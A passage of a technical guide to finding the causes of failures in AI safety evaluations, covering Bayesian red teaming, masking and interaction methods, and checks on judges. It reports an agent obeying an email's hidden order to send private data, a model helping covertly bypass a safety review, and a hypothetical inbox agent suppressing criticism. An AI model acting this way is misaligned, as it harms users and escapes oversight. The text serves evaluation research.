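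### Naming the properties first

The alternative is to score each prompt on named properties, such as its length or whether it contains a goal conflict, and fit the model to those scores. This makes the results much easier to interpret. For example, *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) fitted a mixed-effects regression to 3,035 observations from five language models. The share of failures rose by 0.118 for each unit of log prompt length, with a standard error of 0.037. If the logarithm is natural, doubling a prompt's length is associated with about 8 percentage points more failures. Longer problems may also be harder, so an experiment would need to vary prompt length while keeping difficulty fixed to test whether length itself causes failures.

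A list of named properties may leave out the real driver of failures, which an embedding may still pick up. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes a way to compare the two approaches. The method runs each prompt five times, then uses linguistic features, embeddings, benchmark metadata and measures of how prompts cluster, separately and together, to predict which prompts will fail under further sampling. This comparison can show which description of the prompts predicts failures best, but not which property to change.

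An analyst can also add two kernels together, one over the named features with ARD and one over the embeddings with a single shared lengthscale. If the embedding kernel accounts for much of the variance, the list of named features is probably incomplete. The analyst can then read the prompts where the embedding kernel most increases the predicted failure rate, look for a property they share, and vary it in new runs.

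### Searching for failures

Evaluators have mostly used Gaussian processes on embeddings to find failures. An early example, *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023), tested Bayesian red teaming mainly on chatbots that are now several generations old. A classifier scored each exchange for offensiveness. The search sent 50 random messages from a large pool, fitted a Gaussian process to the scores, and used it to choose the next ten messages, favouring those that seemed likely to cause failures and differed from earlier failures. It repeated the fitting and selection until it had used 20,000 queries. The Gaussian process used a Matérn kernel with ARD over sentence embeddings.

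On a pool of a million machine-written questions for the chatbot BlenderBot-3B, random selection produced failures 0.8% of the time and the guided search 10.3%. A version of the search that could also replace up to three words in each message reached 39.1%. Baselines that used a language model to write new messages reached 5.4% to 12.0%, even though they had access to the chatbot's responses to the entire pool.

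The gain from replacing a few words suggests that small edits can have a large effect and that embeddings can capture such edits, since the search used embeddings to choose the replacements. But these messages were short, and three words would be a much smaller part of a long agent prompt.

Human raters often disagreed with the classifier that judged which test cases were failures. They reviewed 500 test cases from the version of the search that edited messages, run on ConvAI2, a pool of human-written chat messages. The classifier had flagged 224 of these cases, and the raters agreed on 131, or 58%. For the two baselines they checked, the raters agreed with only 38% and 28% of the flags. The search still found far more real failures than the baselines, but an analyst who looked for drivers in the flagged cases would partly be studying the classifier's mistakes.

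#### One named property against an embedding

Lee and colleagues also tested a named property: how offensive the classifier considered the message by itself, before the chatbot replied. One baseline simply sent the 20,000 messages with the highest scores. Another version of the search added this score to the embedding as an extra input. The table shows the percentage of queries that produced failures in BlenderBot-3B:

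| Pool of messages | Random | Embedding | Named score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written by Bloom | 0.8 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 12.4 |
| Questions written by OPT-66B | 4.2 | 11.4 | 41.5 | 52.5 |
| ConvAI2 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 2.8 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 25.2 | 50.2 | 57.2 | 57.5 |

The single score beat the embedding on three of the five pools. It had an advantage because the classifier that produced it also judged the full exchanges. The differences on ConvAI2 may be small because the search was running out of failures to find. That pool has about 116,000 messages, of which about 1.1% cause failures, so no method that only selects messages could exceed roughly 6%.

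In the version that used both, the named score had its own lengthscale, which could in principle have been compared with those of the embedding coordinates. Lee and colleagues reported no lengthscales. Their embeddings have 768 coordinates, and each fit used at most 1,000 results and 20 optimisation steps, starting from the previous fit. That was enough to guide a search, but too little to estimate hundreds of separate lengthscales reliably.

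#### Searching over keywords

Martin, Patrikar and Scherer (2025), in *AutoODD*, searched over named properties, but tested image models instead of language models. A language model agent chose one keyword from each of several categories, such as weather and background. Software turned the keywords into an image and recorded whether the tested model failed. For each category, they fitted a Gaussian process to the embeddings of its keywords. In some runs, the Gaussian processes overrode the agent's choice on 10% of the steps.

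The first task tested a classifier on 100 combinations of digit and colour. Its training data left out one digit, one colour and ten random digit-colour pairs. The second task tested an aircraft-detection system on 1,440 combinations of time of day, cloud, background, season and weather. The Gaussian processes made little difference on the first task. On the second, overriding the agent's choices with those of the Gaussian processes found failures faster than overriding them with random choices, and found many more failures than leaving the agent alone. Letting the agent decide when to consult the Gaussian processes did worse than either kind of override, partly because the agent sometimes repeated tests.

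This is weak evidence, since the results appear only in graphs and several entries in the reference list look like placeholders. The design is also limited because a separate process for each category can learn that fog is risky, but not that fog is risky only over mountains. This may be one reason the method did worse when the failures were ten unrelated pairs of digit and colour.

The search also worked better for the missing colour than for the missing digit. Martin and colleagues attribute this to the digits' embeddings being closer together. If the classifier fails on one digit, a Gaussian process over such embeddings will predict that it also fails on digits with nearby embeddings. Treating the digit as a category with ten unrelated values would avoid this.

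### Estimating the failure rate

A search for failures gives a biased failure rate unless the analyst corrects for how the inputs were chosen. In *ProEval*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) instead used a Gaussian process to predict the result for every prompt in a benchmark and averaged the predictions. Their method chooses the prompts whose results should most reduce uncertainty about that average. They tested 16 models on up to nine benchmarks, counting wrong answers or disagreements with human safety ratings as failures.

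They described prompts in two main ways. The first used other models' results, so that two prompts were similar if the same models tended to fail on both. The second used text embeddings with a Matérn kernel. They allowed each estimate to use only 1% of the benchmark, which was between 7 and 20 prompts. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average errors were:

| Method | Error across the nine benchmarks | Benchmarks where it beat random sampling |
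|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 4.0 to 10.8 points | n/a |
| Other models' results | 0.2 to 6.7 points | 9 |
| Text embeddings | 1.8 to 17.8 points | 2 |

For GPT-4o, by contrast, the embeddings beat random sampling on eight of the nine benchmarks. Some of this difference may be luck, because each embedding figure comes from a single run, while the random-sampling figures are averages of five. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, embeddings that were first adapted to other models' results beat random sampling on four of the nine benchmarks. Text similarity therefore helps in some cases, but not reliably.

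Using other models' results works only if the new model fails in similar ways. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Huang and colleagues identified as an outlier on one benchmark, this approach did worse than random sampling on four of seven benchmarks. In a safety evaluation, the approach could hide a kind of failure that earlier models didn't have, and 20 prompts might not be enough to correct the mistake. The procedure can return no estimate when too few earlier models resemble the new one.

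The main method treats passes and failures as numbers with constant, normally distributed noise, which allows an exact formula for the average. Huang and colleagues also tried a latent function for pass/fail data. They report that it often did worse, with errors of 16.5 points on one benchmark and 5.2 on another, but consider the comparison preliminary. These results do not show which noise model would give better relevance scores.

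Embeddings were more useful for finding failures. In another experiment, Gemini 3 Pro wrote new questions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, based on existing examples. When a Gaussian process over embeddings chose the examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 40% of the general-reasoning questions and 28% of the maths questions. With randomly chosen examples and the same instructions, it failed on 22% and 6%. A search can succeed if the Gaussian process ranks some of the hard questions near the top, but estimating a failure rate requires predictions that are right on average across the whole benchmark.

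### Evidence about lengthscales on prompts

The three systems answer different questions:

| System | Finds failures | Estimates the failure rate | Identifies drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian red teaming | Yes | No | No |
| *AutoODD* | Yes | No | Summarises keywords that appear in failures, without testing their effects |
| *ProEval* | Yes | Yes | No |

Published tests of whether ARD lengthscales recover known drivers from language model prompts are hard to find, although some may exist. The indirect evidence supports using embeddings to search for failures, but gives little reason to treat their lengthscales as explanations. The case for ARD on named features is better because each lengthscale corresponds to something testers can change, but it rests mainly on simulations like those of Hu and Dey, where the true drivers were known but the inputs were not prompts.

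The digit experiment in *AutoODD* suggests a more direct test. Researchers could train a language model to fail more often when one chosen feature is present, draw all the features at random, and check whether ARD ranks the chosen one first. They could then repeat this with smaller effects, and with failures that require two features at once, to find out how strong a driver must be for ARD to detect it.

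## Finding which parts of a single prompt matter

The methods described so far need a list of features and results from many prompts. An evaluator may instead have one long prompt that made an agent fail, and want to know which parts of it mattered. The evaluator can test this by *masking*, which means removing or replacing parts of the prompt and running the agent again. If each of the prompt's n parts is either kept or masked, there are 2^n versions of the prompt. The failure rate is then a function of n binary variables, so the evaluator doesn't need embeddings or any other measure of distance between texts.

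The first step is to rerun the unmasked prompt many times. Otherwise, regression to the mean could make any mask seem to fix it.

### Choosing the parts and the mask

The parts can be words, sentences or whole documents. Words give the most detail, but masking them one by one produces broken sentences, and a 3,000-word prompt has 3,000 parts to test. Sentences are usually a better choice for an agent's instructions. For a long history of emails and tool results, analysts can start with larger parts. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first finds the steps in an agent's history that most raised the probability of its action, then masks sentences within those steps.

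Deleting part of a prompt shortens it and can leave other sentences referring to missing text. A placeholder keeps everything in position but creates text the agent would rarely see in use. Replacing a sentence with a neutral one of similar length looks more natural, but the measured effect is then relative to that replacement. If the result changes with the type of mask, the agent may be reacting to the mask itself.

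The analyst also has to choose what to measure. Many masking methods use the probability that the model would write its original output again. This probability is precise and doesn't require repeated runs, but calculating it requires access to the model's word probabilities, and it covers only one wording of the output. If masking part of the prompt made the inbox agent give a different excuse but still suppress the message, the original output would become less likely while the failure rate stayed the same. The failure rate is the better measure for a safety evaluation, though it is much noisier.

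### A three-sentence example

Suppose an inbox prompt contains these sentences:

- A: Your goal is to get the project approved this week.
- B: The executive will cancel the project if she reads any criticism of it.
- C: The office closes at six today.

The agent suppresses the critical message 42% of the time if the prompt contains both sentences A and B, and 2% of the time otherwise. Sentence C has no effect.

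The *leave-one-out* effect of a sentence is the drop in the failure rate after masking only that sentence. It is 40 points for A, 40 for B and 0 for C. These add up to 80 points, although the three sentences together raise the failure rate by only 40.

*Shapley values* avoid this double counting by applying the averaging rule behind Shapley effects to the failure rate of one prompt. The three sentences can be added in six orders. A adds 40 points in the three orders where B comes before it and nothing in the other three, so its Shapley value is the average, 20 points. B also gets 20 and C gets 0.

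The *interaction* between A and B is the failure rate with both, minus the rate with only A, minus the rate with only B, plus the rate with neither. Here, that is 42 − 2 − 2 + 2, or 40 percentage points, so the whole effect comes from the combination.

Now suppose that either A or B is enough to raise the failure rate to 42%, perhaps because both imply that criticism is unwelcome:

| | Failure needs both A and B | Either A or B is enough |
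|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect of A | 40 | 0 |
| Shapley value of A | 20 | 20 |
| Interaction of A and B | +40 | −40 |

Leave-one-out would miss both sentences in the second case, because each one makes up for the loss of the other. The Shapley values identify the right sentences but are the same in both cases. The interaction is positive in the first case, where removing either sentence is enough, and negative in the second, where a developer would have to remove both.

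### The Fourier expansion

Code each sentence as s = +1 if kept and −1 if masked, as in the factorial designs. When failure needs both A and B, the failure rate in percent is

f = 12 + 10s_A + 10s_B + 10s_A s_B

With both sentences, this gives 12 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 42. With only A, it gives 12 + 10 − 10 − 10 = 2. Any function of n on/off switches can be written in this form, called its *Fourier expansion*:

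f(s) = Σ c_T × (product of s_i over the parts i in T)

The sum runs over all 2^n sets T of parts, including the empty set, whose coefficient is the average failure rate over all masks. Each c_T is the average, over all masks, of f times the product for T. Other scores can be computed from these coefficients. The interaction between two parts, averaged over the settings of the rest, is four times their joint coefficient, or 40 for A and B. A part's Shapley value is twice the sum of c_T/|T| over the odd-sized sets T that contain it, where |T| is the number of parts in T. For A, this is 2 × 10 = 20.

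#### Sparsity instead of smoothness

Only four of the eight possible coefficients in the example are nonzero. Adding 97 irrelevant sentences to the prompt would increase the number of possible coefficients to about 10^30, but still only four would be nonzero. A function with only a few large coefficients is called *sparse*.

Each masked prompt gives one equation for the coefficients. Solving for them normally takes as many equations as unknowns, but a sparse function, which has few large coefficients, needs far fewer because a wrong guess about which ones are large will soon conflict with new results. A prompt with 100 sentences has 5,051 coefficients for sets of up to two sentences. Identifying one of them takes about as much information as 12 yes/no answers, so the number of queries depends mainly on how many coefficients are large.

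Methods that rely on sparsity don't need the smoothness that a Gaussian process assumes. Suppose an agent fails whenever a prompt contains an odd number of three particular sentences. Masking any one of them always changes the outcome, so the outcome for one prompt is a poor predictor of the outcome for a similar prompt. But apart from the average, this function has only one nonzero coefficient. Conversely, if each of 1,000 words of irrelevant mail makes failure slightly more likely, the function is smooth but has 1,000 equally small coefficients. Methods that rely on sparsity could therefore miss the effect of prompt length.

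Some evidence suggests that language models are sparse in this sense. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) pooled the interactions from 20 prompts for each pairing of model and data set, and found that only a few were strong. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) gives conditions under which this should happen. Two of them are that very large groups of words have negligible joint effects and that the output responds monotonically to masking. The second may not hold for safety prompts, where masking a goal conflict reduces failures but masking a rule against hiding messages increases them.

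### SPEX

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use sparsity to find interactions in prompts with about 1,000 parts. Earlier interaction methods, which score every possible combination up to a given size, could handle only about 20. SPEX works as follows:

1. Assign each part at random to some of eight master switches. For each of the 256 settings of these switches, keep a part if an odd number of its switches are on, and run the resulting prompt.
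2. Run the 256 prompts again with a chosen group of parts flipped, so that kept parts become masked and masked parts become kept. Repeat this with about 5 × log₂(n) different groups.
3. Do all of this for three separate random assignments.
4. Use the results to sort the coefficients into 256 bins for each assignment. A bin reveals only the sum of its coefficients, which is the same aliasing that occurs in fractional factorial designs. If few coefficients are large, many bins will contain only one of them.
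5. Identify the large coefficient in each such bin. Flipping a group of parts reverses a coefficient's sign if its set contains an odd number of the flipped parts. Flipping only A, for example, reverses the coefficients for A and for A with B, but not the one for B. The pattern of reversals over all the groups therefore identifies the set.
6. Subtract that coefficient from its bins in the other assignments, which may leave a single large coefficient in some of them, and repeat.

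The groups in step 2 come from an error-correcting code, a method for recovering messages from noisy signals. Step 5 can therefore still succeed when the small coefficients in a bin make some of the signs wrong.

For a prompt with 1,000 parts, SPEX needs about 38,000 queries. That is far fewer than the 10^301 possible masks, or even the 166 million possible groups of three parts, but it is still many runs to explain one prompt.

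In one demonstration, Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed the error mostly to the two uses of "trolley". SPEX found an interaction among both uses of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was answering the familiar version of the puzzle. Rewriting the question without those words would test this more directly.

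### ProxySPEX

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of queries in *ProxySPEX* by also assuming that when a set of parts has a large coefficient, its smaller subsets usually do too. In the three-sentence example, A and B each have their own coefficient as well as a joint one. The researchers tested this assumption on 20 samples from a film-review sentiment task and an image-captioning task. For each large coefficient, they removed one part at a time from its set and found that, on average, more than 80% of the smaller sets also had coefficients among the largest.

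ProxySPEX has four steps:

1. Mask random subsets of the parts and query the model on each version.
2. Fit *gradient-boosted trees* to the results. Each tree asks a series of questions about which parts are present, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones.
3. Convert the trees into Fourier coefficients.
4. Keep the largest coefficients. About 200 were enough in the two tasks they examined. If it improves predictions on held-out data, re-estimate those coefficients with a regression.

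The conversion in step 3 is exact. Suppose a tree first splits on whether the prompt contains A and predicts 2% if it doesn't. If the prompt does contain A, the tree splits on B and predicts 42% with B and 2% without it, which is 22 + 20s_B. The average of the two A branches is 12 + 10s_B. Subtracting the branch without A from the branch with A, halving the result and multiplying by s_A gives 10s_A + 10s_A s_B. The sum of these two expressions is the expansion above.

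ProxySPEX matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the queries. For a prompt with 100 parts, SPEX needs roughly 20,000 queries, so ProxySPEX would need about 2,000. It was only about three times faster for sentiment and five times faster for captioning, because fitting the trees also takes time.

The trees work less well when an interaction has no smaller effects to guide the splits. For example, an agent might fail when exactly one of two contradictory sentences is present, but not when both are, because they cancel each other out. Neither sentence has an effect on average, so a tree is unlikely to split on either. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness in simulations with interactions among five parts and no smaller ones.

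### How accurate the reconstructions are

Both teams measured *faithfulness*, which is how well the fitted function predicts the model's output on new random masks. They scored it with R², the share of the variance in the output that the predictions explain. Kang and colleagues used 10,000 test masks per prompt, and Butler and colleagues used 1,000.

In the three-sentence example, the best function that scores each sentence separately has an R² of 0.67, because a third of the variance comes from the interaction. If failure required five sentences together, the R² would be only 0.16.

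Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on sentiment in film reviews and on questions that require combining several Wikipedia articles or doing counting or arithmetic over a passage. SPEX reconstructed outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score each part separately. Butler and colleagues used the same three tasks plus image captioning. They found that ProxySPEX was about 15–25% more faithful on average than the LASSO, a regression that scores each part separately and sets most scores to zero. SPEX was competitive with the LASSO only at the larger query budgets they tried.

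These scores may not show how well a method explains the original prompt. Random masks remove about half of the parts, so a test version of a 1,000-word prompt almost always has between 450 and 550 words left. Both teams therefore also masked the parts that each method ranked as most important and measured how much the output changed. Masking the parts chosen by ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than masking those chosen by single-part methods.

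Analysts could also keep each part with a probability of 90% instead of 50%. The masked prompts would read more like the original, and if failure needed five particular sentences, 59% of the masked prompts would contain all five, compared with 3% when each part is kept half the time. The drawback is that each sentence would be missing from only a tenth of the runs. ProxySPEX's trees can learn from such masks, but SPEX needs specially designed ones.

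### Pass/fail noise

The tests of SPEX and ProxySPEX used scores and probabilities calculated by the models, which don't depend on randomly sampled words. Pass/fail results from sampled responses vary between runs, so testers need many more runs. If masking a sentence reduces the failure rate from 10% to 2%, they need about 135 runs of each version to detect the difference reliably. Leave-one-out on a 50-sentence prompt, which compares 50 masked versions with the original, would take about 6,900 runs.

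Random masks need fewer runs because each run provides information about every sentence. When fitting a function to them, running new masks is usually better than repeating the same ones, for the same reason that new prompts are usually better than repeats.

Checking the fit does require running each test mask several times. In the three-sentence example, even a perfect function would have an R² of only 0.28 when predicting single runs, because most of their variance is due to chance. When predicting the average of 20 runs per test mask, its R² could reach 0.89.

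Repeated runs of the unmasked prompt are a useful control. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses a similar control for agents' actions. It replaces one action in a failed run, lets the agent continue five times, and compares the results with five continuations from the original action. Five is a small sample for judging a single change. If the agent succeeds about half the time, the difference in success rate between two sets of five has a standard error of about 32 percentage points.

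### Tests on agent failures

Some 2026 studies have tried using masking to find which parts of the input led to an agent's actions, including unsafe ones. Qian and colleagues built eight agent histories with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In one, an email contained hidden instructions to ignore previous orders and send private address data to an outsider, and the agent obeyed. Their method correctly identified the email, and then the malicious sentence within it.

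For each important step, they checked whether the top-ranked sentence was one that all five human annotators had chosen. Leave-one-out succeeded 81% of the time, as did *ContextCite*, which fits a sparse linear function to random masks. Their own method succeeded 94% of the time. It adds the drop in log probability when a sentence is missing to the change when that sentence is the only one left. The log probability for the full text cancels out, so the score is

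log p(action | only this sentence) − log p(action | everything except this sentence)

In the three-sentence example, this method ranks A and B above C whether failure requires both or either alone is enough, while leave-one-out detects no effect in the second case. But the scores are all multiples of one sixteenth, so the gap between 81% and 94% may be only two sixteenths. The annotators' judgments of which sentences were likely to matter may also differ from what influenced the agent.

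Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, ran a larger test with much lower scores. They wrote 1,396 questions about agents' actions, such as which policy an action relied on or what led to an unsafe one. On the 1,041 questions in the main test, leave-one-out and ContextCite ranked the correct source first in only 32–45% of cases. Liu and colleagues' own method, which uses gradients instead of masking, scored 38–57% and was faster.

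Masking might do better in a safety evaluation. Liu and colleagues masked the inputs of small substitute models, not those of the agent that had acted. They also ran the masking methods without the question, although the correct source depended on it. The scores combine all types of question, so they don't measure how well masking traces unsafe behaviour specifically.

### Combining results from many prompts

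An explanation of one prompt may not apply to others. For example, sentence B might matter only because of how its prompt states the agent's goal. To look for a general pattern, the testers can label the sentences in a set of failing prompts by type, such as goal conflicts, threats and deadlines. They can then keep or mask each type at random in every prompt, and fit a logistic regression with a separate intercept for each prompt.

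It is best to mask all sentences of the same type together. If a prompt states the goal conflict twice, masking only one of the statements may not change the model's behavior, and Shapley values would split the credit between the two.

As with other effects, the uncertainty depends mainly on the number of prompts. Suppose masking the goal conflict reduces the failure rate by 8 points on average across 40 prompts, and the measured reductions have a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of the average is 10/√40, or about 1.6 points. The report should also give the spread, because the same average could come from a 16-point reduction in half the prompts and none in the rest.

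These results come from prompts that already produce failures, so the testers still need to confirm the results on new prompts. Masking also can't show the effect of something that isn't in the prompt. In the inbox example, a notice of human review prevents most of the failures caused by a goal conflict, but if a failing prompt lacks that notice, the testers would have to add it to see its effect.

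## Testing whether a reported feature causes the failures

Regression, relevance rankings and masking all produce lists of features that seem to affect the failure rate. Some of those features will be on the list by luck. Others will be there because the testers' edit also changed something else, or because the feature affects the judge and not the agent. Four checks can catch most of these mistakes:

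| Check, in order | Withdraw the claim if |
|---|---|
| Rerun on fresh prompts | The effect is close to zero in a test large enough to detect the reported effect |
| Change only the reported feature | The effect disappears when the rest of the prompt stays the same |
| Compare with an edit of equal size that should not matter | The control edit changes the failure rate about as much, in the same direction |
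| Try other scenarios and models | The effect appears nowhere else (a narrower claim about the original scenario and model may still be true) |

Judge errors can imitate a driver at every step, so the testers also have to check the judge.

### Fresh prompts

The analyst should write down the claim, for example that a goal conflict adds 8 points to the failure rate, before testing it on new scenarios. Reusing the prompts that suggested the claim would be circular analysis.

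A negative result means little if the test is too small. With about 135 runs per version, a test has 80% power to distinguish a 10% failure rate from a 2% rate, so it would miss a real difference of that size one time in five. About 220 runs per version would reduce that to one time in twenty. If the interval from the new test includes both zero and 8 points, the result is inconclusive and the testers need more runs.

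#### Many candidate features

The more features an analyst tests, the more will appear statistically significant by chance. If 200 features have no effect, testing each at the 5% level will produce about ten false findings. Suppose the list also contains ten real drivers, and the test has an 80% chance of detecting each one. The analyst would then report about 18 features, more than half of them false.

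One solution is for the testers to hold out a second set of scenarios, as large as the first, and use it to test only the 18 features that passed the search. On average, about six of the real drivers and 0.5 false findings would pass again. The testers have to hold out whole scenarios rather than individual runs, because runs of the same prompt share its wording.

Held-out data also give a fairer estimate of each effect's size. Suppose a deadline adds 2 points, with a standard error of 1.5 points. The estimate is significant at the 5% level only if it exceeds 2.9 points, so any search that finds this effect will overestimate it by at least 45%.

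If there are too few data to split, the analyst can control the false discovery rate. The usual method, published by Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg in 1995, sorts the features by *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the feature had no effect. With 200 features and a target of 10%, the analyst finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.10 × k/200, and reports the first k features. The analyst can report ten features only if the tenth-smallest p-value is at most 0.005. This keeps the false discovery rate at or below 10% if the tests are independent. Unlike knockoffs, this method can select a single feature, but it needs valid p-values, which ARD lengthscales do not provide.

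A confirmation test of only a few claims can use a stricter standard. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) names ten primary comparisons and applies Holm's correction, which limits the chance of any false finding among them to 5%. The smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on until one fails. The paper treats its other results as secondary or descriptive.

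### Changing only the reported feature

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automated this check. Its system collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, and a language model picks out unexpected behaviour. An agent then proposes causes and tests them by editing the prompt and collecting new responses. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30. In another case, a model helped with covertly bypassing a safety review, and the system traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold".

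Many plausible causes fail such tests. Karvonen and colleagues built a set of false claims from edits that the agent considered promising but that changed the behaviour by at most 15 points. They also warn that many of the system's explanations are probably partly wrong or miss important causes.

Thirty responses are enough to detect a drop from 26 failures to one, but not the smaller effects common in safety evaluations. If the inbox agent's failure rate fell from 10% to 2%, the testers would expect three failures in 30 responses before the edit and 0.6 after it.

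#### Unintended changes

If a program assembles prompts from a template, testers can add or remove one passage without changing the rest. Features such as tone run through the whole text, so changing them means rewriting it. Testers often have a language model do the rewriting, but it may change more than they asked for. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos when it rewrote a text, whatever property it had been asked to change.

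The simplest way to measure unintended changes is to compare the two versions on everything the testers can count or label, such as length, typos and tone. This misses changes that nobody thought to list. To detect those, Reber and colleagues rewrite each text twice, with the second rewrite restoring the feature's original value. They then score the texts with a reward model, a model used to score responses during training. If the rewriter changed only the intended feature, the scores after two rewrites should have the same distribution as the original scores. When they tried this with positive and negative sentiment, the distribution shifted.

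The second rewrite can also correct the estimate. Suppose a goal conflict adds 8 points to the inbox agent's failure rate, and the rewriter's tidying adds 3:

| Version | Goal conflict | Tidied | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | No | 10% |
| Rewritten once | No | Yes | 5% |
| Rewritten twice | Yes | Yes | 13% |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite underestimates the effect at 5 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct 8 points, because both were tidied. Tidying caused the 3-point gap between the original and the second rewrite.

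This correction assumes that the rewriter makes the same kinds of unintended change in both directions. If it added urgent language whenever it inserted a goal conflict, the estimate would include the effect of the urgency. The correction also assumes that unintended changes do not interact with the feature, so it would fail if tidying mattered only when there was a conflict.

### A control edit of equal size

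Even a minimal edit to a feature also changes the wording, and models can react to almost any change in wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. The two rates are so close that they give little reason to think gender matters more than any other edit, although the first alone would suggest that the model is sensitive to gender.

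One recommended control is to compare the edit under test with paraphrases that change about the same share of the text, since larger edits tend to cause larger changes in the model's output. A reanalysis applied this control to an earlier study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on medical advice, and found only 5 of 120 tests significant. At the usual 5% level, about six would be significant by chance if none of the edits had a special effect.

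Some real effects still show up with the control. In another data set, where models infer people's occupations from their biographies, Yang and colleagues found clear gender bias, because changing the gender consistently pushed the answers in one direction. The share of changed answers does not show direction, so testers in a safety evaluation should compare failure rates instead.

Suppose deleting the goal conflict from inbox prompts lowers the failure rate from 10% to 2%. If deleting an equally long passage about an uncontroversial decision lowers it only to 9%, about 7 of the 8 percentage points come from the content of the conflict. If deleting the control passage lowers it to 3%, most of the effect comes from shortening the prompt, and the analyst should withdraw the claim about goal conflicts. The most direct test is to compare the failure rates of the two edited versions.

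### Other scenarios and models

A feature that passes the first three checks may still matter only in one plot or for one model. The propensity study tested for this by estimating effects separately in each combination of model and environment. The uncertainty should then come from the spread between scenarios. Suppose the inbox testers measure the effect of a goal conflict precisely in six different scenarios:

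| Effects in the six scenarios, in points | Average | 95% interval for the average over similar scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 14, 10, 9, 8, 5, 2 | 8 | 4 to 12 |
| 48, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | −13 to 29 |

The first row supports a general claim. For the second row, the analyst should limit the claim to one scenario and look for what is unusual about it. More runs of the same six scenarios would not narrow either interval.

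Evaluators often report intervals that leave out this variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents on command-line tasks. The published intervals include only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When the reanalysis added variation between tasks and between the programs that run the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

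Results from a second model that never fails, with or without the feature, neither confirm nor refute the claim that the feature causes failures. If the second model does fail but the feature has no effect on its failures, the claim applies only to the first model.

### Errors by the judge

A judge can miss failures or raise false alarms, which are safe outputs that it wrongly flags. The failure rate it reports is

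judged rate = (share of failures caught) × (true rate) + (false-alarm rate) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a feature raises the true failure rate from 1% to 3%:

| Judge | Judged rates | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 1% and 3% | 3 | 2 points |
| Flags 2% of safe outputs | 3.0% and 4.9% | 1.7 | 2.0 points |
| Misses half of the failures | 0.5% and 1.5% | 3 | 1 point |

False alarms mostly reduce the ratio of the two failure rates, because they add almost the same amount to both. Missed failures reduce the difference between the rates, and a judge can miss many. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a judge found only about a fifth of the failure patterns in an agent that handles transactions, and concludes that a judged failure rate near zero gives almost no information about the true rate.

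If the testers know the error rates, they can reverse the formula:

true rate = (judged rate − false-alarm rate) / (share of failures caught − false-alarm rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes how to estimate these error rates from a human-labelled sample. When failures are rare, the sample has to be large. If people label 200 safe outputs and find that the judge wrongly flagged four, the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. Even if the judge catches every failure, a judged failure rate of 3% would then be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from zero to about 2.5%.

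#### Evidence from jailbreak benchmarks

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much the choice of judge can change the measured success rate. They tested eight methods of getting models to comply with harmful requests, using 50 requests and three small open models. For one method, keyword matching gave a success rate of 96.0%, the highest of the eight, while a language model judge with a detailed rubric gave 2.7%, the lowest.

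The keyword rule counts any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success. In a review of 50 responses from one model, 31 only restated the request. But the team did not validate any of the three judges against independent labels, and the judges define success differently, so the gap between 96.0% and 2.7% does not measure either judge's error rate.

Nguyen and colleagues also explain why searching for failures makes false alarms more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe outputs and a search makes 50 independent attempts per request, the judge will flag at least one output for 39.5% of requests, even if every output is safe. Any features the analyst finds in those "failures" would reflect the judge's mistakes.

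#### A feature that confuses the judge

The errors in the table do not create an effect where none exists, because the judge makes them equally often with and without the feature. If its error rates depend on the feature, it can. Suppose a threat to replace the inbox agent has no effect on whether it suppresses messages, and the true failure rate is 3% either way. The threat does make the agent mention its replacement in its replies, which the judge sometimes mistakes for misconduct. The judge flags 2% of safe outputs without the threat and 6% with it:

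| | True rate | Judged rate | Corrected with one false-alarm rate (4%) | Corrected separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 3% | 4.9% | 1.0% | 3% |
| Threat | 3% | 8.8% | 5.0% | 3% |

The threat appears to raise the failure rate by almost 4 percentage points, but this effect is false, and more runs would only make it more statistically significant. Correcting the rates with and without the threat using the judge's average false-alarm rate increases the ratio between them from 1.8 to about 5. Removing the false effect requires correcting each rate with the judge's false-alarm rate for that condition.

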